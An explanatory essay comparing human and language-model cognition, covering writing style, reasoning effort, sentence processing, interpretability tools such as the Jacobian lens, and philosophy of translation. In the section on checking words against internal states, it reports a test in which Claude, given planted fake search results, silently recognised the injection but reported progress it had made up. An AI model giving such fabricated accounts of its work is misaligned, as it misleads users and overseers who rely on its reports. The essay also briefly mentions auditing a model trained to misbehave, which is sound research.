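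A model pretrained on human text would copy the human pattern anyway. Suppose 95 writers in 100 put "back" straight after "gave" when the object is long. A model with no preference would give each order a probability of 0.5 and receive an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gave the usual order 0.95 would receive

−0.95 × ln 0.95 − 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

Training on human text pushes a model towards word orders that suit human memory, even if the model could handle others just as well. Human-like dependency lengths (the distances between grammatically linked words) therefore can't show that the model shares our memory limits.

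A small mismatch would be more interesting, and Alberto Muñoz-Ortiz, Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez and David Vilares reported one in 2024. In English news text, people kept related words closer together, relative to what was possible, than the tested models did. A writer who had learned this habit without needing it to reduce the load on memory might produce this pattern. But those models are now old, and many things besides memory affect sentence structure.

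### Differences in style

Differences in style between people's writing and models' writing can change quickly. In 2023, people's news sentences were about 10–20% longer than models'. By 2025, models' sentences were 15–30% longer than people's, according to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026). Both generations of models produce text in broadly the same way, so the reversal probably came from changes in training.

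The longer sentences weren't more complicated. A computer grammar hand-written by linguists needed less time and memory to analyse them than to analyse human sentences. It could analyse nearly 99% of sentences from the newest models and 94–95% of the human ones. The 2025 models also wrote far fewer short sentences and fragments.

Researchers also measure information density, or how much each word adds to what a reader could already guess, usually with surprisal, which has the same formula as the penalty in pretraining. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), average surprisal was 6.51% lower in model text than in matching human text. The models also chose longer and rarer words, which slow readers down, and the predicted reading time per word was higher overall.

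*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a study in which the gap was much larger. Ilinykh and colleagues compared 60 human stories about film clips with stories by five models, and used other models to measure perplexity. Measured with one of these other models, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.6 (about 3.8 bits per token), and the machine stories had values between 3.1 and 4.3 (about 1.6 to 2.1 bits per token).

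Lappin suggests that human stories may be more original and reflect deeper understanding. A simpler explanation for the difference in perplexity is that the sampling routine usually favours likely words. Raising the temperature would make the machine stories less predictable without adding understanding.

In 2025 Alex Reinhart and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on the table", two to five times as often as people. They used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", one and a half to two times as often. These differences were larger in the tuned models than in base models, which have had only pretraining. Tuning doesn't change the network's design, so the extra difference must come from what developers reward.

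Other findings conflict. GPT-4o used passives without an agent about half as often as people, but *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* cites earlier work in which models favoured the passive. That earlier work also found that models used a narrower vocabulary, whereas *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* reports a more varied vocabulary. Such habits may identify a particular model, but they are weak evidence about how models think in general.

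Studies more consistently find that machine text is less varied than human text. In *Domain Regeneration* (2025), models rewrote human text with less variation in sentence length and fewer very long sentences. A human editor who enforces a house style has the same effect, so this alone does not show that a model has a mind unlike ours.

### Effort on easy and hard problems

Human text rarely records how long its author had to think, so a model can't copy human effort as easily as it copies style. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems and compared people's response times with the length of the model's chains of thought.

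The researchers compared people and a model on seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took both the least effort, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, took the most. Across the seven kinds, the correlation between people's times and the model's token counts was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Among problems of the same kind it averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times.

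Very different methods can produce highly correlated measures of effort. On reversed lists of 4, 8 and 16 items, insertion sort makes 6, 28 and 120 comparisons, and merge sort makes 4, 12 and 32. If we take logarithms of these counts, as researchers usually do with response times, their correlation is above 0.99. Both counts rise because longer lists take more work to sort. To tell the algorithms apart, we have to keep the length fixed and change the starting order, which affects insertion sort far more than merge sort.

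Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism, and gave a bird and a car as an example. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similar pattern of effort in models and people, not the same algorithm. Ivan Vankov and colleagues suspected that the length of a model's chain of thought reflects wordiness learned in training. They cited a model that wrote at length about 2 + 2, and found that changing its effort setting barely affected accuracy on five of six tasks.

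In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested the effort setting on two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Within tasks, the correlations between the models' token counts and human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly differed between low, medium and high effort. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the setting barely changed the length of the chains of thought, and on arithmetic it changed almost nothing. The correlation can't change if the token counts stay the same, so this is weak evidence that it would hold under a real change in effort.

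Their arithmetic results are more informative. The harder version of a problem, such as one with three numbers instead of two, took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were 16 comparisons repeated at three settings, so they are much weaker evidence than 48 independent tests would be. A more specific pattern also matched. People took reliably longer on problems with carrying when the problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's chain lengths showed the same difference.

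General wordiness wouldn't explain that pattern, but a model that writes out column addition needs extra tokens for the carry, whatever happens in its activations. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying, but researchers didn't find that step in its computation. The match with human effort could therefore come from a written method that the model learned from people.

Copying text isn't enough to produce the match, though. Hu and Wang cite earlier experiments with student models trained to imitate reasoning models' chains of thought. The students still wrote long chains, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for their teachers. Rewarding correct answers seems to teach a model to write more when a problem needs more work, and doing so would produce a similar pattern in any competent solver.

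Models don't always distribute their effort sensibly. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes how researchers trained models to make their thinking times additive. If one question takes 300 tokens and an unrelated one takes 500, the two together should take about 800. This training reduced one small model's deviation from additivity by 40.5% and improved its accuracy, so its original training hadn't fully taught it to match effort to the task.

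### Choosing the best explanation

A model might learn that certain forms of problem are usually hard and write more whenever it sees one. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to prevent this by using everyday stories whose form gave no sign of difficulty. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence.

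In one item, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver chooses between Alec jumping up in front of everyone and the expected answer, his phone ringing during a performance. Across four groups, 120 people answered 160 such questions, 40 each.

Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people's response times with the models' token counts. Correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with GPT-OSS-120B the highest and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, which hadn't had R1's reasoning training, had a correlation of 0.20. The difference between V3 and R1 was too small for the study to detect reliably, so the data don't show that reasoning training produced R1's correlation.

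People's times also vary for reasons that no model could predict. GPT-OSS-120B accounted for about 35% of the variation that remained after allowing for this noise. Averaging many sampled runs raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, because single runs can be unusually long or short.

People also tended to miss the same questions as R1, answering 82.5% correctly when R1 was right and 47.8% when it was wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence against memorised answers. But each question had only two options, so people scored slightly below chance on the ones R1 missed. Some of those questions may have had two good explanations, or an expected answer that was wrong. Agreement on them would show that people and models read the stories similarly, but not that they reasoned in the same way.

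### Sentences that people misread

Problems that are hard because of a particular human limit offer a better comparison. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people and 31 models on seven types of sentence. Four of the types were garden paths, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation before the sentence ends. In the first example below, readers tend to assume that the man hunted the deer.

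The table gives the percentage of correct answers. OpenAI doesn't let users turn off these models' reasoning, so the researchers used the lowest effort setting as their version of "without thinking".

| Difficulty | Example | People | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path: false object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3 | 49 | 32 |
| Garden path: verb that looks like a noun | The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5 | 66 | 45 |
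| Several negations | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0 | 64 | 83 |
| Garden path: hidden clause | The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7 | 56 | 45 |
| Two nested clauses | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| Two similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Garden path: false main verb | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7 | 95 | 65 |

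People averaged 28.3%, o3 averaged 74.5%, and GPT-5 with high effort reached 88.9%. These scores exaggerate the difference between people and models, because people saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and had five seconds to answer before being marked wrong. The models had the whole sentence, and the prompts included worked examples of simpler questions.

Random guessing scores about 50% on yes-or-no questions. People did worse because many sentences led them to the wrong answer, so a weak model that guesses can outscore them without understanding the sentences better. Qwen-0.6B averaged 47.7%, close to chance. Comparing results on each sentence with results on a plainer version is more useful. Mid-level models did worse on the difficult version, as people did, while the weakest did badly on both and the strongest did well on both.

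GPT-5's order of difficulty differed from people's. The sentence type with the chef was the easiest for people but only the fourth easiest for GPT-5. GPT-5's scores in the table have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's, while o4-mini's reached 0.93, so some models order the types almost exactly as people do.

GPT-5 had almost no trouble with nested clauses. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that these sentences strain human working memory, while garden paths require a reader to discard a mistaken interpretation. A transformer keeps activations for every earlier word, which would help with nesting. In most models, though, later words can't change the activations already computed at earlier positions, so the activations at "deer" can't reflect "ran". This may be one reason garden paths remain difficult. If so, people and models would share this weakness because both process sentences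 from left to right.

The memory explanation needs direct tests, because earlier comparisons of people and models on nested sentences misled researchers. Lappin describes a 2022 study in which GPT-2 and similar models did worse than chance at matching verbs to nouns in longer nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen later noticed that people had received instructions for the task and the models hadn't. He gave two examples to a newer model with 7 billion weights before testing it, and it did at least as well as people.

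Models can also be affected by context that people ignore. When people rate how natural a sentence sounds, reading an unrelated text first pushes their ratings towards the middle of the scale. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, an unrelated picture had this effect on models that process images, but had little such effect on people. According to Lappin, this is because people filter out the picture, while the model keeps it in its input. This difference is better evidence of different processing than models' frequent use of participles, because people and models rated the same material and the task didn't require the picture.

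Errors in causal reasoning can also distinguish people from models. Suppose it rains on half of all days, a sprinkler independently runs on half of all days, and either one always makes the grass wet. If the grass is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 67%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance falls back to 50%, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. People tend not to lower their estimates enough. Most models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* didn't share this bias and followed the stated rules more closely, whereas people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes.

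The difference suggests that people and models approach these questions differently, but training on textbook probability could also produce it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 25 models on everyday causal questions and argues that they share mechanisms. The result may therefore depend on whether a question looks like a textbook exercise or ordinary conversation.

### Thinking aloud

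Psychologists sometimes record people saying what they are thinking while they solve a problem. These recordings are the closest human equivalent to a chain of thought. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 utterances from ten chemistry students. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark.

When one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay the problem out step by step, then gave a full solution. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. Giving it the problem and the tutor's feedback widened both differences. With this extra information, the model also predicted that the students would get 83% of the steps right, but they got about 36% right.

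These results come from a model imitating a novice, not solving the problem for itself. Borchers and colleagues suggest that it had learned from polished solutions, which leave out hesitation and false starts. Human experts also find it hard to imagine what beginners don't know. Raw chains of thought can be far less tidy; in one, o3 wrote "Ok I'm going insane".

A fairer comparison would use raw chains of thought from a reasoning model and recordings of skilled people thinking aloud as they work on the same problems. Even then, similar transcripts wouldn't show that people and models use words in the same way. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the modern think-aloud method, argued that simply voicing one's thoughts may slow thinking but doesn't change its course. A model, however, reads its chain of thought back as input, so the words can change what it computes next.

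### Languages that nobody speaks

A network trained from scratch on an invented language has no human examples of that language to copy, so linguists have used such networks to test whether they share people's learning biases. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that we can learn nothing about human language from language models because the models can learn "impossible" languages just as well as real ones. An impossible language might put "not" after the third word of every sentence. Human grammars place words by their role in a phrase rather than by counting positions.

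In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained some small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and others on altered versions, in which words were shuffled or reversed, or a verb's ending was moved four places to the right. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

Random shuffling would make a language harder for any learner. Five different words can appear in 120 orders, which adds up to log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, of uncertainty to the sentence. Reversal adds none, because the probability of a pair of words is the same from either end:

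P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

A perfect predictor would do equally well on English and reversed English. When a network does worse on a fixed, reversible rearrangement of English, the difference comes from how that network learns. Networks seem to learn more easily when nearby words help to predict the next one. People also keep related words close together, but they may do so because of memory, while the pattern in networks may come from the training method.

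Tim Hunter objected that moving a verb's ending four places changes both the kind of rule and the ending's distance from the verb. A fair test would compare a counting rule with an equally unfamiliar rule based on phrases. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than its impossible versions, though some impossible languages were at least as easy for it as some real ones. The same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues tested a wider range of languages and changes, but found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

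At most, these experiments give evidence of a weak preference for local patterns in one small, old kind of model. They don't show that the model shares a human sense of grammar. Researchers could compare people and networks more directly by teaching both the same invented language and looking at their mistakes as they learn. The simulations in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* make such comparisons possible because they use miniature languages based on an experiment with people.

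## Checking a model's words against its internal states

Finished text, mistakes and chain lengths can suggest that a model works differently from a person, but they don't show what it was computing when it wrote a particular sentence. Researchers with access to the model's activations can translate them into words and compare the translation with what it wrote.

A model's words can differ a great deal from its internal states. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for recent research on how AI models work, and an auditor returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded the team that does this research. Claude ignored the results and reported progress that it had made up. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that while Claude read the results, its activations favoured the words "fake",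 "fraud" and "injection". (A prompt injection is text that someone plants to manipulate a model.) A person who saw only the reply might think Claude had overlooked the results, when it had apparently recognised them as a trick.

In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option it normally rejects. The word "BUT" then became prominent in its activations. In 88% of cases, Claude went on to argue for the option anyway.

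### What the model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic got these words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A very small change to the activations at one position in a middle layer also changes the activations in the last layer, both at that position and at later ones. A table called a Jacobian lists the size of every such change. The researchers computed this table for 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged the results to get one table, J, for each layer.

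To read a set of activations h, they multiply it by J, which estimates its effect on the last layer. The model's own output step, W, then turns that estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" is a rescaling that the model always applies before its output step. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that these activations would, on average, push the model most strongly to write, immediately or later.

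Averaging removes effects that depend on a single context. Suppose a pattern of activations raises the score of "spider" by 2, 3, 1 and 2 in four passages. It also raises the score of "home" by 5 in the first passage but lowers it by 2, 1 and 2 in the others. The average is 2 for "spider" and 0 for "home", so the lens shows only "spider".

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output step directly to a middle layer. It works well near the end of the network but often returns meaningless fragments in earlier layers, where the model arranges information differently.

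The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction in the activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the mixtures to a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights, and call the set of these mixtures the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

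In the first third of the network, the lens shows mostly noise, and in the last few layers it shows the next word. When Claude counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the layers in between, though Claude never wrote either word.

### Five tests of a workspace

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists of many specialised processes that work separately, and that a person becomes aware of a piece of information when a "global workspace" shares it among them. Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from this theory and tested whether the J-space has them, but took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

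People can usually name what they have in mind. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude named rugby.

People can also hold one thing in mind while doing another, and Claude did something similar when it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers. Telling Claude not to think about something worked badly, as it does with people. In a test with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the readout. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, but neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept.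 Claude may have registered its own failure, but the instruction alone could also have produced these words.

The third property is that deliberate reasoning uses the workspace. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated step produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the step worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. The two swaps should have worked at the same depth if the direction for "ant" had changed the answer only because it contained some of the direction for "6".

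Any direction that represents a spider might have had this effect, so the researchers also split each concept's activations into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped each part separately. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each swap worked.

| Task | J-space part | The rest | The rest, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item from a category | 59 | 5 | 0 |
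| Answering a two-step question | 61 | 28 | 6 |

The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variation in the first task and 10–15% in the second. The rest had little effect, and that effect depended mostly on changing the J-space later in the network.

The lens can also show the order of some steps. Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's ranking about 70% of the way through the network, followed by 42 and, in the last layers, 49. The model had done three dependent steps in the usual order, though its output showed only the answer. All three numbers had started rising together in earlier layers, so the model may have been narrowing them down in parallel before it settled them one by one.

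A shared workspace should make one piece of information available for many purposes. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in Claude's internal states during prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the right answer for China each time. But similar swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. The swaps failed mostly where the original word was weak in the lens.

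The fifth property is selectivity, which means that routine processing should not need the workspace. Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. It then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for all eight passages tested.

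Claude also uses the length of a line to decide where to break it. Numbers appeared in the lens when the researchers asked how long a line was, but not while Claude was deciding where to break one. Changing these numbers altered Claude's answer from 46 to 65, but a similar change during ordinary writing did not affect the line breaks. A model can therefore use information to write without having it in a form it can report.

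### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also blocked much of the J-space at once. At each position, they removed the ten strongest word directions from a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just stop the model from saying what it was about to say.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, recognise its mood and find an answer in a passage. It did as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but much worse when it had to produce a fact from memory. On two-step questions, the strongest blocking reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5's.

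Blocking the J-space hurt Claude's performance on school arithmetic much less when Claude could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. The written steps probably held some of what the J-space otherwise would have. This supports the view that a model can use its chain of thought to reach its answer, at least on problems like these.

Blocking a narrower range of layers also made Claude's account of its own stream of consciousness detached and mechanical. Its description of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years changed in the same way, so the effect wasn't specific to what Claude wrote about itself.

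These results make Claude look both more and less like a person than its text alone suggests. Much of its deliberate reasoning uses representations that correspond to ordinary words, so someone who reads them can follow some of the steps it doesn't write down. But most of the variation in its activations lies outside the J-space, and so does much of the processing it uses to write. People seem to have a similar division. An English speaker knows she is talking about her neighbour but can't observe how she puts the words in order.

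Variation measures how much the activations differ from one moment to the next, and a small difference can determine an answer. The small share of variation therefore doesn't mean that only a tenth of Claude's thinking can be put into words.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired Anthropic's experiments, and Anthropic invited them to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark and suggest that brains and language models may have reached the same solution because both need to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results.

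Researchers look for a sudden change in brain activity called ignition. About a quarter of a second after a person sees an image, activity strengthens, spreads widely and sustains itself. If the image is too faint to notice, there is only a local response that soon fades. An image right at the threshold sometimes sets off ignition and sometimes doesn't.

After Dehaene and Naccache wrote their first draft, Anthropic added a similar test. Researchers put a mixture of the token vectors for two countries into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activations varied with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply to one country or the other.

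The switch looks like ignition, but it appeared in the activations as a whole and was only somewhat sharper in the J-space. Wu and colleagues had also found that one of two blended words comes to dominate within a forward pass, so this may be a general feature of these networks rather than specific evidence of a workspace.

Capacity is also hard to compare. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while the J-space contains around 25 active words, many of which describe the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the list contained only animals, the lens showed nearly all 80 once Claude had read the first few, including those still to come. The model was probably representing the category through a cluster of related words. Soon after the list changed to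 colours, the lens stopped showing the animals.

Dehaene and Naccache stress several other differences. They expect the brain's workspace to depend on specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network. Loops in the brain sustain its activity, even when a person is resting. Claude has no such loops within a forward pass, though its many layers and the tokens it writes may partly make up for them. Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its long-term connections.

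Claude's access to earlier text is the difference from humans most likely to show in its language. Attention can retrieve activations from thousands of words back, while a person's working memory fades within seconds. GPT-5's ease with nested clauses is consistent with this difference.

Dehaene and Naccache also describe a test of self-control. A passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and Claude had to name either the country these implied or a different one. When researchers removed the direction for France from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France, but it failed to avoid the name about five times as often. People likewise need more control to hold back an obvious word than to say it.

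The commentary isn't fully independent, since its authors exchanged ideas with Anthropic and were assessing evidence for their own theory. Dehaene also used Claude to help with the first draft.

### Replications and objections

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he says the evidence convinced him that models have a working memory for intermediate results. He is less sure about the finer details and suspects some won't hold for other models. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

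In Nanda's example, a model given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" retrieves basketball when it reaches "Jordan", before the text has mentioned a sport. It also retrieves Chicago, which it doesn't need to complete the sentence. Many people would probably also think of basketball at that point.

The comparison with a global workspace has less support. Nanda gives no strong opinion on it, and four other invited commentators, including Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, consider the case inconclusive.

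One commenter on the LessWrong post *a global workspace in language models* argued that Anthropic had found a good way to identify meaningful directions, but no separation between conscious-like and unconscious-like information. The two kinds are indeed not in separate places, because the same activations carry both and the word directions together can cover the whole space. But the Spanish passages show that Claude uses them separately, since changing the J-space altered what it said about the language and left its Spanish intact.

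*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, an essay on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness because the method starts from what a model can put into words. For questions about cognition, this circularity mainly affects the first of the five properties. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so the directions affect what Claude reports, as expected. The method did not guarantee that the same directions would also carry the steps of a calculation.

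### Describing activations in sentences

A list of words doesn't show how the words fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could refer to one spider's eight legs or to the legs of eight spiders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that produces whole descriptions.

One method of describing a model's activations in text uses two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and describes it in text. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate of the activation. Training adjusts both models together so that the estimate comes close to the original. The description "a question about how many legs a spider has" would give the reconstructor much more information than "an animal".

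AI agents used these descriptions to investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents did better than agents using other methods and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Gurnee and colleagues note that the method takes much more computation than the Jacobian lens and may produce claims that don't reflect the activations.

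Accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains the information the reconstructor needs, but a person may still understand the text differently. Networks that learn together can develop a private code, as networks in communication games do. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a quiet harbour" whenever the activation was about tax law. The reconstructor could learn this and rebuild the activation perfectly, but a human reader would think the activation was about a harbour.

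Rewording the descriptions would help detect such a code. If the reconstructor does just as well with a reworded description such as "a peaceful port", it is probably using the ordinary meaning. If it does much worse, the exact words may be a code, or the reconstructor might just be sensitive to unfamiliar phrasing.

### Translators that know only human words

Both methods can report results only in human words, whatever the activations contain. A colour meter limited to "red", "green" and "blue" would report turquoise as green or blue, and its readings would never show that it lacked a name for the colour. The Jacobian lens likewise ranks the tokens for any activation, so some word always comes first, even if none fits.

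Sometimes nobody can make sense of the words the lens ranks highest. They could be noise or a poor translation of a concept that has no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet tell which. They also don't know whether the first third of the network contains no such concepts or the lens just can't read them there.

The swapping experiments partly answer this objection. If wordless concepts had carried the answers, changing everything outside the J-space should have had a large effect, but the effect was small. However, the researchers built these tests around intermediate steps with familiar names, such as "spider" and "France", so the tests can't show how Claude reasons when the intermediate step has no name.

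Numbers may be an example. Swapping number words often failed, either because Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or because it represents them in a form that doesn't match the words. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models would be hard to translate, since no ordinary word means "every number with the same last digit".

A lens's vocabulary also affects what it can detect. In Qwen, Nanda found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" that became active on ambiguous sentences and seemed to affect how the model handled them. English needs several words for this, so a lens with only English tokens might have missed it. He describes this evidence as preliminary.

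In September 2026 Mickens argued more broadly that language can always fail to represent the computation behind it, a problem he called linguistic illegibility. With enough tokens, someone could print all the activations, but that complete record would explain almost nothing to a person. A short explanation has to leave out most of the detail, and may leave out something that matters.

By this argument, no readable account is guaranteed to be complete, but some may still succeed. Claude's own explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. Researchers found by other means that it had used an unfamiliar method with two parallel calculations, which they could describe in one sentence of ordinary language. That description leaves out nearly all the numbers in the network, but researchers can still use it to predict what should happen when they change one of the calculations.

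### Chess concepts without names

A system that never learned human language is a better place to look for concepts without human names. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for new concepts and reported in PNAS in 2025 that they had taught some of them to grandmasters.

Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished its chosen lines of play from weaker ones it had considered. They then tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented from example positions, and discarded those it couldn't learn. To find concepts that were new to people, they compared the activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and kept the directions that the human games explained less well than AlphaZero's games did.

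Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles.

With only four players, all of them would have improved by chance one time in sixteen if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse. Practice with unusual positions could also have helped them, regardless of the concept being taught. Comparing them with players who practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the solutions.

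The result still suggests that people can learn a machine's concept before anyone has a word for it. The grandmasters learned from example positions and moves, and the researchers tested them on the moves they chose. Chess makes this unusually easy, because people and AlphaZero share the same board, rules and goal. The selection also favoured concepts that can be learned from a few examples, so if AlphaZero has concepts that no person could learn, the first filter probably removed many of them.

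## Whether a radically different mind could be recognised from its language

The chess study leaves open whether a reader could recognise a concept that people can't learn. Philosophers argued about this decades before language models existed. Some thought that recognition is limited by the reader, who can identify another mind's language only by finding familiar thoughts in it.

### One word, several translations

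The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also refer to attached rabbit parts or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present wherever there is a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts.

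The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask a speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to show that "gavagai" doesn't mean a rabbit part. But she has to ask in the speaker's language, and she has only guessed which word means "same". If that word really means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker will say yes even if "gavagai" does mean a rabbit part. Quine argued that a linguist can always adjust the rest of the dictionary like this, so that several incompatible translations fit everything the speakers say or would say. In his view, no further fact makes one of them right.

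The philosopher Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that a translation should also explain how speakers build sentences out of words. Suppose a brown rabbit has one white foot and the speakers reject the description "white gavagai". If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", they should accept it, since the foot is a white rabbit part. A defender of Quine can reply that the speakers' word for "white" means "part of a white animal" in such phrases. That also fits the evidence, but each such change makes the dictionary more complicated. Whether this matters depends on whether simplicity makes a translation more likely to be true or only easier to use.

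Quine's problem of indeterminate translation looks less serious when someone reads a language model's English, because the reader starts with the ordinary meanings of the words. It arises again when researchers label a model's internal features by reading the passages that activate them, because several labels may fit the same passages. Experiments can rule out some labels. The "timid hare" in one of Claude's poems showed that the model's "rabbit" feature represents more than the word, but it couldn't establish whether the feature represents rabbits or stages of rabbits.

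### Davidson's argument

Quine was concerned that a language could have too many translations, while the philosopher Davidson (1974) asked in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* whether it could have none. He held that people share a conceptual scheme, a system of categories for describing the world, if they can translate each other's languages. Speakers with a wholly different scheme would then have a language that we couldn't translate at all, and we would need some other way to know that it was a language.

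A language is often said to organise the world. Davidson argued that it can do this only by picking out things in the world, just as a person can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it. If a language picks out the same things we do, we can translate its words for them.

It is also common to say that a language fits experience. But for a theory to fit all possible evidence, Davidson argued, is just for it to be true. An alien scheme would therefore consist of sentences that are mostly true and that we can't translate. He thought we have no grasp of truth in a foreign language apart from translation, and he relied here on the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory theory of truth for German, for instance, has to imply statements such as

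"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white

and the right-hand side translates the German sentence. "True but untranslatable" is then a test that nobody could apply.

Using an interpreter doesn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian says he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would have to ask how we knew he was translating, and then whether we had understood his Saturnian correctly.

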